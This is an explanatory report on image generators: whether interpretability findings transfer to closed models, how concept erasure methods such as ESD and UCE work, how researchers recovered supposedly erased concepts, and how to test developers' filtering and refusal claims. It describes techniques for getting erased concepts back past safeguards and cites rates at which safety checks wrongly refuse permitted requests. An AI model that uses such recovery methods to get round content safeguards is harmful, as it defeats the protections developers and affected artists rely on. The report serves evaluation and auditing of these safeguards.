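A separate vision model then matched each picture to one of 24 candidate objects for BAGEL and one of 12 for the others. To check the method, the researchers also moved the names towards real words such as "elephant". The table gives the share of pictures the vision model matched correctly.

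| Model | How it draws | How it represents pictures it is given | Before the edit | After the edit (best layer) | With a real word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Flow matching | Encoder trained on meaning | 3.6% | 58.4% | Not given |
| Janus-Pro (small version) | Autoregressive | Encoder trained on meaning | 5.2% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Discrete diffusion | Codebook | 10.4% | 16.7% | 65.6% |
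| Omni-Diffusion | Masked diffusion | Codebook | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The edit worked about equally well in Janus-Pro and in BAGEL, which generates images by a method related to diffusion. It had the most effect a little over a quarter of the way through BAGEL's layers and about an eighth of the way through Janus-Pro's, and the effect had largely faded by halfway in both. The other two models produced the right pictures when names were moved towards real words, which shows that the editing itself worked, but not when names were moved towards pictures.

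Qiu and colleagues attribute the split to how each model represents its input images. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use encoders whose vectors reflect what a picture shows, while the other two use codebooks designed to reproduce its appearance. This is plausible, but the two models in which the edit failed are also the only two that generate images by discrete diffusion. With only four models, the experiment can't show which of these differences explains the result.

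If Qiu and colleagues are right, a researcher couldn't tell whether the edit would work in ChatGPT Images just from knowing that it is autoregressive. The researcher would need to know what kind of visual encoder it has, which is the part that differs among Yan and colleagues' four candidate designs for GPT-4o.

### From open models to a closed one

Researchers can test whether a finding transfers between open models, and the results so far vary by finding. The order of position and colour held in all three autoregressive models that Huang tested, but the edit for new objects worked in two of four models.

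Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on a closed generator. The open models give only a rough idea of how often such findings hold, because a closed generator isn't a random draw from the same population. It may be much larger, and the company may have trained it differently or added parts that no open model has. A finding is more likely to carry over to a closed generator if it holds in very different open models than if it holds only in closely related ones.

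Some findings may also hold in the closed model simply because of its design. If GPT-4o predicts a small, coarse version of each picture before the larger ones, as Lin and colleagues suspect, layout will necessarily come first. Correctly guessing that order would then not be evidence that Huang's result had carried over.

### A prediction to check through an API

Researchers can still work out what an internal finding implies about the pictures a model makes, then look for that in the closed system's output. For example, *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) examines how FLUX.2, a later open model in the same line as FLUX.1, uses a reference picture. Suppose a user supplies a plain orange card and writes "draw a boat in this colour". The words don't name the colour, so it has to come from the card. The colour information could go directly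 from the card to the new picture, or the instruction's text tokens could pick it up and pass it on.

Ge and colleagues blocked each route, one at a time. In another experiment, they copied the text tokens' activations from a run with one reference picture into a run with a different picture.

| Result | Colour | Style | A person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost when text couldn't draw on the reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
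| Lost when the new picture couldn't draw on the reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Transferred with the text tokens' activations | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |

The text tokens carried most of the information about colour and style, while a person's identity mostly bypassed them. Most of this information was in the padding tokens, which fill out a short instruction to a standard length. Copying only the padding transferred the colour in 85.0% of cases, compared with 0.4% for copying only the instruction's own tokens. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the pictures.

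The finding doesn't apply even to every open diffusion model. Qwen-Image-Edit, the editing version of Alibaba's Qwen Image, processes the reference picture together with the instruction in its text encoder, so its text vectors contain information about the picture from the start. Ge and colleagues say it is therefore not meaningful to ask whether the vectors pick it up later. In a plain autoregressive generator, each token draws only on earlier ones, so the instruction tokens could contain information about the reference picture only if the picture came first. A generator that accepts prompts of any length might also have no padding.

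A researcher who suspects that a closed generator handles colour as FLUX.2 does could test this by adding irrelevant sentences to the instruction. Ge and colleagues suggest that the amount of padding limits how much the text tokens can carry, and a longer instruction leaves less padding. If the closed generator works the same way, the added sentences should make it lose the reference colour more often without making faces less recognisable. The researcher would need to check this prediction on FLUX.2 first, because if it fails there, it can't be used to detect the same mechanism elsewhere.

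If it succeeds, the researcher can run the test through the API, with 200 pictures for each condition. Imagine that the colour matches in 92% of pictures with the short instruction and 74% with the long one, a drop of 18 points, give or take about 7. Faces remain recognisable in 80% and 78%, a difference well within the margin of error. The prediction has passed, but several other mechanisms could produce the same result:

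- A chat model describes the card in words when it rewrites the prompt, and it sometimes omits the colour when the instruction is long. The portrait reaches the generator as a picture.
- The generator has one encoder for a picture's general content and another for its exact appearance, and long instructions interfere only with the first.
- The added sentences change the colours themselves. A paragraph about the sea, for instance, could make the boats bluer.
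- The company trained the model heavily to preserve faces, so they survive distractions that weaken everything else.

If a generator that works like FLUX.2 would pass this test with probability 0.8 and the alternatives taken together would pass with probability 0.6, a researcher who began at even odds should end at

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

Better tests could rule out some of the alternatives. The researcher could vary the subject of the added sentences and, on routes that return the revised prompt, check whether it names the colour. The researcher could also use two shades of orange that people call by the same name. If the boats reliably reproduced the difference between the shades, an ordinary verbal description would be an unlikely explanation, although a chat model could write each shade as a numerical code. The design with two encoders would be much harder to rule out,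 because it could treat colours and faces just as FLUX.2 does.

A failed prediction would also be ambiguous, because if the colour survived the long instruction, the text tokens might still be carrying it in a system with spare padding.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful experiment on open models would be to train two generators, one by diffusion and one autoregressively, on the same images and captions with the same visual encoder, and then apply the same interventions to both. A second pair that used a codebook instead of the encoder would show whether Qiu and colleagues' edit depends on the encoder or on the generation method.

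The developer of a closed generator could settle whether the model has a particular component by describing its design. The description would have to cover whether the model has a separate text encoder, what kind of visual encoder it uses, whether its image tokens are discrete, and in what order it produces them.

To establish that a component does the same job or responds the same way in a closed model, someone has to intervene in that model. They could copy activations between runs or block a route, as Ge and colleagues did, and publish only how often the pictures changed. Each such test would settle one finding. If 18 out of 20 varied findings from open models held up, researchers would have good reason to expect the next one to hold in that generator, but if only half did, they would need to test each new finding separately.

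## What "removing a concept" has meant in open models

A developer who says it has removed Orla Venn's style from its generator may have left her paintings out of the training data, edited the weights after training, altered the activations during image generation, or put a filter around the model. People have called all four "removal", but they leave very different amounts of information about her style in the weights.

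A filter blocks some of a generator's pictures but leaves the generator itself unchanged. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a checker that returned a black picture when it detected something unsafe. Because the code and weights were public, users could easily switch the checker off, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*.

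Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the steering code gets the concept back. It can be weak as well. Shabalin and colleagues needed much more complex prompts to subtract a feature from FLUX.1's pictures than to add one, and steering at every denoising step introduced visible flaws. *Concept Corrector* (2025) describes a method that combines steering and filtering. A detector checks the unfinished picture at two points, and if it finds the unwanted concept, the program corrects the rest of the run.

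Leaving material out of the training data is in principle the most thorough of the four methods, but it depends on finding all the material. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues ran the same 4,703 prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0, and a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from 1.4 and 417 from 2.0. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the filtering may not explain the whole drop.

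### Training a model away from a concept

Editing the weights is much cheaper than retraining. The method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and no pictures. It starts with two copies of the model and keeps one frozen. If $\epsilon_c$ is the noise the frozen copy predicts when the prompt names the concept, and $\epsilon_u$ the noise it predicts without a prompt, the other copy learns to predict

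$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c) = \epsilon_u - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

when it sees the name. The number $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the model learns to move away from the concept. If $\epsilon_u$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon_c$ is 0.5 at some position in the grid, then with $\eta = 1$ the new target is −0.1.

The formula comes from asking for a new distribution of pictures,

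$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

in which a picture $x$ becomes less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the concept $c$. But the training only sets what the model predicts when the prompt names the concept. It affects other routes to the same picture indirectly, if at all.

One version of ESD, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. Gandikota and colleagues recommended it for artists' styles because it mostly preserved other painters' styles. The other version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, and they used it for nudity, which can appear in pictures whose prompts never mention it.

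The first results looked good for artistic styles and nudity, but objects were harder to erase. Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly more than real works by a similar artist (3.16), and after ESD-x the score fell to 1.12. ESD-u cut the number of pictures flagged for nudity from 796 to 134. When the researchers erased churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures, down from 73.8%, and in some cases the edit had only removed the cross from the building. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

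Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later tests did not support this claim.

### Solving for new weights

Later in 2023, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) replaced the training with algebra in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Their method, UCE, changes the matrices that turn each word's vector into a key and a value in the cross-attention layers. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be one of these matrices. The user supplies a set $E$ of concepts to edit, each with a vector $c_i$ and a target output $v_i^*$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. The new matrix $W$ minimises

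$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

and a formula gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

To erase a painter, the user can set the target to the old matrix's output for the word "art". For nudity, the target is its output for an empty prompt. The calculation takes less than a minute.

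Suppose each word vector has two numbers and the old matrix is the single row $(6, 2)$. "Venn" is $(1, 0)$ and produces 6, "harbour" is $(0, 1)$ and produces 2, and "art" is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and produces 4. The edit changes the row to $(4, 2)$, so that "Venn" produces 4, as "art" did, and "harbour" still produces 2. But the vector $(1, 1)$, which used to produce 8, now produces 6, the old value for "Venn". The edit didn't change the layers that turned a 6 into a Venn harbour, so they can presumably still do it. In a real model, one vector would have to reproduce the old keys and values in every edited layer. An exact match may not exist, though a close one could be enough.

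UCE did better than ESD-u on ordinary prompts. Across ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of UCE's pictures and 12.6% of ESD-u's, and UCE did less damage to the other nine classes. Gandikota and colleagues could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of quality. When they erased 500, image quality collapsed, with FID rising from 14.5 to 72.4, and they suggested that a model needs to retain some minimum number of artists to produce good images.

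Researchers are still developing such formulas. *Empty SPACE* (2026) applies the update repeatedly and produces a matrix that is mostly zeros. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) builds its edit from activations recorded during denoising instead of from the words' vectors.

### Testing what is left

Both 2023 papers tested removal largely by prompting the edited model and looking at the pictures. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tried harder to bring the concepts back. Those colleagues included Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had worked on both ESD and UCE.

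They distinguish edits that destroy a model's knowledge of a concept from edits that leave the knowledge intact but make the model avoid the concept when a prompt names it. After the first kind of edit, even if the model starts generating a church, it produces something similar instead. Avoidance is a form of suppression, in which a model rarely outputs a concept but can still produce it.

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to remove ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested the edited models in four ways. They searched for inputs that would bring the concept back. They gave the edited model either a picture with a region to fill in or a partly denoised image from the original model to finish. They added extra noise during denoising so that the model could reach a wider range of images. They also tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as the edit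 grew stronger.

The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept. For the third column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that had not been erased.

| Method | Prompt with the concept's name | Input found by search | Finishing the original's picture | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
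| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

RECE extends UCE by repeatedly removing inputs that still produce the concept, and STEREO searches for such inputs and trains the model against them. The task-vector method trains a model towards the concept and then moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent directly makes pictures of the concept less likely.

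All seven methods appear to work in the first column, which approximates what someone typing ordinary prompts would see. The search recovered most of what UCE and ESD-x had supposedly removed. The methods that resisted it best also did the most damage to everything else. Some of gradient ascent's low numbers may come from that damage, since a model that draws badly in general will also draw churches badly.

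No single test found everything. The task-vector model resisted the search but could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Even in the models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO, adding noise sometimes brought back a church that two kinds of search had failed to recover.

However, the recovery rates can overstate how much of a concept survived the edit. Textual inversion, the search technique behind the second column, was developed to make models draw new things, such as a user's own pet, from a few example pictures, so its success doesn't prove that the concept was still in the model. A picture already contains some of the concept after the original model has run for ten steps, and for the noise test Lu and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. In the test with a missing region, the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part that was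 never hidden, and it still recognised the concept 61.7% of the time after gradient ascent. Without a fair baseline, such as a model never trained on pictures of churches, 71% measures how easily someone can get churches out of the edited model, and only roughly how much information about them remains in it.

### Erasure with a sparse autoencoder

UCE edits every cross-attention layer because it has no way of telling which of them matter for a concept. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find out first. Their method, *Concept Acupuncturist*, starts from publicly available autoencoders for four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo. It gives each feature $f$ in a block the score

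$$s_f = \frac{\mu_c(f)}{\sum_{f'} \mu_c(f')} - \frac{\mu_{\neg c}(f)}{\sum_{f'} \mu_{\neg c}(f')}$$

where $\mu_c(f)$ is the feature's average activation on prompts that contain the concept and $\mu_{\neg c}(f)$ its average on prompts that don't. The program picks the block with the highest-scoring feature and keeps every feature there that scores at least a fifth as much.

Next it multiplies the activations of those features by a negative number, and the decoder turns the result into a corrected output for the block. In the toy autoencoder with features for water, masts and dusk, a factor of −1 would turn "dusk" at strength 5 into −5, and the corrected output would be $(-3, -4)$ instead of $(3, 4)$. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the one block to produce the corrected outputs by itself, while leaving its outputs for other prompts unchanged. After that they no longer need the autoencoder,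 which is an advantage over steering. Three steering methods they timed on SDXL-Turbo made each picture take 14% to 126% longer.

Xiahou and colleagues tried to remove nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. With their method, when SDXL-Turbo made pictures in one step, a classifier did not detect the target in 80.0% of them on average, compared with 43.7% for the best rival method. With four steps, the figures were 69.1% and 45.0%. Parachutes still appeared more than half the time in both settings.

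Some of these success rates can mislead. The method's one-step rate for Van Gogh was 95.9%, but the classifier also did not detect Van Gogh in 57.7% of the unedited model's pictures. With four steps, the unedited model's failure rate was only 7.7%, and the method's success rate was 62.5%. A method can also score well by ruining the model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the steering method SAEUron beat Concept Acupuncturist by 97.4% to 95.4%, but its FID was much worse, at 267 against 82. ESD removed parachutes from 82.8% of SDXL-Turbo's four-step pictures, but it did so by turning them into dense, cartoonish abstractions.

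The evidence that the concepts stay removed is weaker. Prompts designed to bring nudity back succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% on the unedited model. ConceptPrune, which deletes neurons, had an even lower rate of 1.4%. But the researchers took the prompts from an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and prompts made for one model often work poorly on another.

Xiahou and colleagues also proposed two measures of removal inside the model, which compare the autoencoder's features before and after the edit. Their method scored 0.90 and 0.96 out of 1, well ahead of the others. They concede that these measures may favour methods built on autoencoders. This is a serious concern here, because they trained the block to suppress the same features that the measures examine. An independent test would need a different autoencoder, or the kinds of partial picture that Lu and colleagues used.

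### Autoregressive models

Researchers developed these methods for diffusion models, and some work only on them. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules out MACE, a method for erasing up to 100 concepts at once, for autoregressive models because it depends on denoising schedules. The paper treats UCE as independent of architecture but adds that it needs cross-attention matrices, which Janus-Pro lacks. Someone could apply UCE's formula to Janus-Pro's ordinary attention matrices, but those process image tokens as well as words, so an edit aimed at a painter's name might also disrupt image generation.

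Fine-tuning transfers more easily. *EAR: Erasing Concepts from Unified Autoregressive Models* (2025) fine-tunes Janus-Pro, adding up the training signal over windows of image tokens and masking part of the loss to protect content unrelated to the concept.

*Obliviate* (2026) keeps ESD's idea of a frozen teacher with negative guidance and tests it on three autoregressive models. As with ESD, stronger guidance generally erased more but reduced image quality more, and the usable strength varied by model. Liquid did best with a strength between 2 and 3, where FID stayed close to the original model's. EMU3-GEN's pictures deteriorated sharply under strong guidance. Janus-Pro tolerated higher values, with diminishing returns. A strength chosen on one model therefore doesn't reliably suit another, even within the autoregressive family.

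The tests for remaining knowledge also need adapting, because Janus-Pro has no denoising steps to add noise to. A researcher could still have the original model draw the first rows of a picture and let the edited model finish it. Huang found that Janus-Pro determines an object's position before its colour, so the handover should come early. The more rows the original model draws, the more information about the removed concept it supplies to the edited model.

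### Why final weights cannot prove unlearning

Erasing a concept is meant to limit what a model can draw, whereas unlearning, in the older sense of the word, aims to make a model behave as if certain items had never been in its training set. A company could therefore stop its generator from imitating Venn and still have a model that her 400 paintings helped to shape.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights alone, because different training data can lead to the same weights. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch of examples. Suppose one batch holds a Venn painting with a gradient of 3 and a photograph with a gradient of 1, and another holds two photographs with gradients of 2. Both batches average 2, so they move the weight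 by the same amount. Someone who found such a substitute for every batch with a Venn in it could write a training history without her that ends at exactly the company's current weights.

The company could then claim to have unlearned the paintings without changing anything, and its weights would be consistent with the claim. Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to records of each training step, since those may also be forged. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor can check only whether the company ran a suitable algorithm in a way that allowed outside scrutiny.

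In practice, a forger has to settle for batches that nearly match, and an unusual painting may be hard to replace. The argument rules out proof, but weights can still be evidence. It also limits what an inspector with white-box access can establish for Venn. Getting a Venn harbour out of the edited weights would refute the claim that the model can't imitate her. If every test in Lu and colleagues' collection finds nothing, the inspector has good evidence that the ability is gone or well hidden, but still doesn't know whether the company ever removed her paintings from the training data. Retraining without them in front of an auditor would be much more convincing, though training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours.

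## Checking removal claims about closed generators

When researchers erase a concept from an open model, others can take the edited weights and try to bring the concept back. Developers of closed generators, who seldom claim to have erased anything, mostly say that they filtered the training data, trained the model to soften certain requests, or put checks around it. Each kind of claim needs a different test, and outsiders can run only some of these tests.

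### What developers say they have done

OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures after filtering out violent and sexual ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that without the filter, the model would learn to produce such images on request and might even produce them for harmless prompts. The filter removed about 5% of the data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. That is at least ten million pictures, many of them harmless. OpenAI accepted the loss because it is easier to add data later than to remove what a model has already learned.

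OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, claims that this filtering "minimized DALL·E 2's exposure to these concepts". That claim describes the training data, not how much the model learned from the explicit pictures the filter missed.

OpenAI tested the effect of filtering training data by training two versions of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL-E 2, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced much less explicit material. If the two versions were otherwise alike, this test isolates the effect of filtering better than a comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which also have different text encoders. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they have neither the data nor a version of the model trained without filtering.

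OpenAI described "an effort to filter the most explicit content" from DALL-E 3's training data, meaning graphic sex and violence and some hate symbols. It loosened the broad filters it had used for DALL-E 2 and added narrower ones, partly because the broad ones had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. "Filtered" therefore meant different things for the two models. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI says only that its classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful material in training. No test of the finished model could refute that claim, because removing even one explicit picture in ten would have reduced the use of such material.

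Other claims concern what the system will return. OpenAI tried to prevent its DALL-E models from depicting adult public figures. With 4o image generation, it began to allow such pictures but let people opt out of being depicted. An opt-out that takes effect after training is almost certainly a block, because OpenAI is unlikely to retrain its generator for each person who asks.

Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* also describes blocking. It says that the company's API checks prompts and uploaded pictures, and that customers can set the strictness from 0 (strictest) to 5, with 2 as the default. Customers can change this setting from one request to the next, so it is a property of the filter and not of what the model has learned. A study that reports how often this API blocks requests has to report the setting too.

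| Claim | What the developer changed | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 had little exposure to explicit pictures | Training data | Nothing since the model left the API; before that, how often explicit pictures came back |
| Images 2.0 in thinking mode turns forbidden requests into safe ones | The model's training | Whether the pictures that come back are acceptable |
| 4o image generation declines living artists' styles | A refusal | How often it declines for a list of artists |
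| Public figures can opt out of 4o image generation | Probably a block | Whether it still draws someone who has publicly opted out |
| Images 2.5 blocks forbidden pictures | Checks around the model | What gets through, and how often a request is visibly blocked |

### Living artists and studio styles

When OpenAI introduced DALL-E 3 in 2023, it set the system to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. The refusals took effect immediately but did not change the model. OpenAI also let artists ask it to exclude their pictures from the training of future models, which could not affect models it had already trained.

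OpenAI said that 4o image generation can produce pictures resembling some artists' work when a prompt names them, and that it had added a refusal for living artists. Since OpenAI says the model can still produce these styles, nobody needs to test whether it erased them.

Suppose ChatGPT refuses to draw a harbour in the style of Orla Venn, a living painter. Venn can't infer that the generator has learned her style, because a rule about living artists may also apply to painters whose work the model never saw. A researcher could check this by inventing painters, stating in the prompt that they are alive, and comparing the refusal rate with the rate for real living painters. If the system refuses 90% of the requests in both groups, a refusal is no evidence either way about what the generator has learned.

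OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists was tested in March 2025, when users made many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. The rule predated the trend, although eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* presented it as ending the trend. OpenAI's card bears the launch date, and eWeek noted that the DALL-E 3 card had the same wording. At the time, OpenAI's position was to decline the styles of individual living artists but allow broader studio styles.

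That line is hard to draw when a studio's look owes so much to one director. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* notes that Miyazaki is still alive and quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, on policies against images that "directly mimic any living artists' work". This may be a narrower promise than the one in the card, because a picture can share a painter's style without copying any of her paintings.

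What counts as a failure depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose a researcher generates 100 pictures from prompts that name a studio, and judges find that 80 resemble the films of one living director and 2 closely copy a particular frame. The system has no failures if the rule covers only prompts that name a living artist, 80 if it covers any picture in a living artist's style, and 2 if it covers only copies. All three results describe the system's behaviour, so an API is enough to establish them, provided the researcher chooses the standard before looking at the pictures.

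### What a blocked request shows

OpenAI's developer guide explains the stage labels in the API's error messages. "Input" means the prompt or an uploaded picture caused the block, "output" means a check on the result caused it, and "unknown" covers rare cases where the origin is unclear. The messages don't include the classifiers' own labels or scores.

An input block gives the researcher no evidence of what the generator would have drawn. Even after an output block, the researcher knows only that another model rejected an image that nobody outside OpenAI can see.

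Safeguards' refusals are often mistaken on difficult prompts. OpenAI measured how often the safeguards for 4o image generation let a forbidden picture through and how often they refused a permitted request, first with only the checks on prompts and pictures, then with the chat model's refusals added.

| Test prompts | Forbidden result, checks only | Forbidden result, with chat refusals | Permitted request refused, checks only | Permitted request refused, with chat refusals |
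|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| The same, erotic content only | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The full system refused about one in seven permitted requests among the testers' prompts, but fewer than one in 100 among prompts based on real use. A researcher who probes near the edge of the rules should therefore expect many mistaken blocks, and can't treat each block as proof that the generator would have delivered a forbidden picture. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no comparable figure for mistaken refusals.

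Researchers can still learn from visible blocks by counting them across many prompts. A researcher can send the same set of permitted prompts every month, such as requests for classical sculpture, and record how many the system blocks and at which stage. OpenAI's API also offers two levels of filtering, "auto" and "low". If the system blocks more of the same prompts at one level than at the other, the filter is the likely cause, since nothing suggests that the setting changes the generator.

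### Two modes with the same final rate

In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, thinking mode's advantage over the ordinary "instant" mode almost disappeared in the output users would have seen, and OpenAI published enough numbers for readers to work out why.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated from adversarial prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke OpenAI's rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
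| Of those, caught by the check on pictures | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the check on prompts | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

If $v$ is the share of pictures that break the rules and $c$ is the share of those that the checks catch, the share that reaches users is

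$$v(1-c)$$

which comes to $0.220 \times 0.039 \approx 0.87\%$ in instant mode and $0.067 \times 0.125 \approx 0.84\%$ in thinking mode. The generator in thinking mode broke the rules about a third as often, but the checks missed about three times as large a share of what it got wrong. OpenAI doesn't explain the second change. A likely reason is that training removed the obvious cases and left those that are hard to recognise. The check on prompts caught 77.2% of the bad pictures in instant mode and only 47.8% in thinking mode, which fits.

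The comparison has limits. An AI grader labelled each picture as breaking the rules or not, based on a consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI also ran the same prompts several times in thinking mode to collect enough failures, so the 6,944 pictures don't represent 6,944 different requests. Even if they did, the 0.03 percentage point gap between the two final rates would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

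OpenAI counted what each check would have caught across the same set of pictures. This required generating pictures for prompts that the first check would have stopped, which an outsider can't do.

An outsider could still get some evidence of the difference between the modes from the notices of blocked requests. If the checks blocked only pictures that broke the rules, an outsider who sent the same prompts would find 21.1% blocked in instant mode and 5.8% in thinking mode. If the checks also blocked a tenth of the acceptable pictures, the outsider would see 28.9% and 15.2%, and the generators would seem more alike than they are. Two equally compliant generators could also produce the same figures if one had stricter checks. Someone has to look at the blocked pictures to tell these explanations apart.

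### What "blocked" covers in the 2.5 card

OpenAI sorted its results for Images 2.5 differently, into safe pictures, blocked requests and forbidden pictures shown. The table puts Sunburst's results on prompts for forbidden sexual images beside those of two other models:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst 2.5 | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Flare 2.5 | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
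| Images 2.0, on the same prompts | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

OpenAI's middle column, "Unsafe Generation Blocked", counts every prompt that the moderation system blocked with no image shown. Despite its name, the column can include prompts blocked before the generator ran. The generator's own failure rate across all the test prompts would be 89.6% if it would have drawn something forbidden for every blocked prompt, and 0.52% if it would have drawn something acceptable for all of them. The published numbers are compatible with any rate in between, so they give almost no information about how far OpenAI removed sexual content from the model itself.

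OpenAI relies on blocking much more for sexual content than for some other subjects. On prompts designed to produce hateful pictures, Sunburst returned an acceptable picture 87.7% of the time and the system blocked only 11.9%.

The apparent halving of failures from one model to the next is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the smallest number that fits all nine percentages is 193. If there were 193 prompts, Sunburst let through one forbidden picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.01% to 2.9%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often the models showed forbidden pictures was statistically significant.

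Failure rates from different cards aren't comparable either. Images 2.0 let through less than 0.9% on the prompts in its own card but 1.64% on the full set of prompts in the 2.5 card. OpenAI had changed the test, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. *Deployment safety* describes OpenAI's later card for Images 2.6 as covering the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Comparing 2.6 with 2.5 requires results for both on the same prompts.

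### What zero failures can show

OpenAI reports that Images 2.5 showed no forbidden pictures in response to prompts about extremism. To interpret a zero, a reader needs to know how many attempts lie behind it. Srivastava's rule for the number of queries needed to catch a rare behaviour can be turned around. At the same 95% level, it gives the largest failure rate $p$ that remains plausible after $n$ independent attempts without a failure:

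$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 7%.

A larger test gives a tighter bound. A researcher who asks for Venn's style 5,000 times and gets no imitation can put the rate of imitation below about 0.06%. On a service that makes 4 billion pictures a week, a rate of 0.06% would still mean 2.4 million imitations a week, if the test prompts resembled what people ask for.

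The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 5,000 pictures came from 50 prompts, run 100 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does. The researcher has effectively made only 50 attempts, and the bound on the share of prompts that fail is 6%. The bound also rises if the person or program examining the pictures misses some imitations. If they recognise only 80%, the bound for 5,000 independent attempts rises from 0.06% to 0.075%.

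Blocked requests further weaken the result as evidence about the generator. If the system refused 4,900 of the 5,000 requests before the generator ran, only 100 requests tested whether the generator could imitate Venn, so the bound on its own rate is about 3%. The refusals may also have removed the requests most likely to produce an imitation. The full 5,000 requests still support a claim about the deployed system. Both bounds apply only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test, and someone who phrases a request differently may get a different rate.

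### What researchers may not test

Outside researchers can't lawfully collect the images needed to check a removal claim about child sexual abuse imagery. In the UK, making a realistic image of this kind is a crime even when a computer generates it. Neither UK law nor US federal law has a general exception for safety research. A researcher who prompts for such an image, hoping for a refusal, may commit an offence if the safeguard fails.

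In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then before Parliament. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Even if the bill passed, only testers designated by ministers could use the scheme. A university group that wanted to rely on it would have to confirm that the power was in force and that the designation covered its work.

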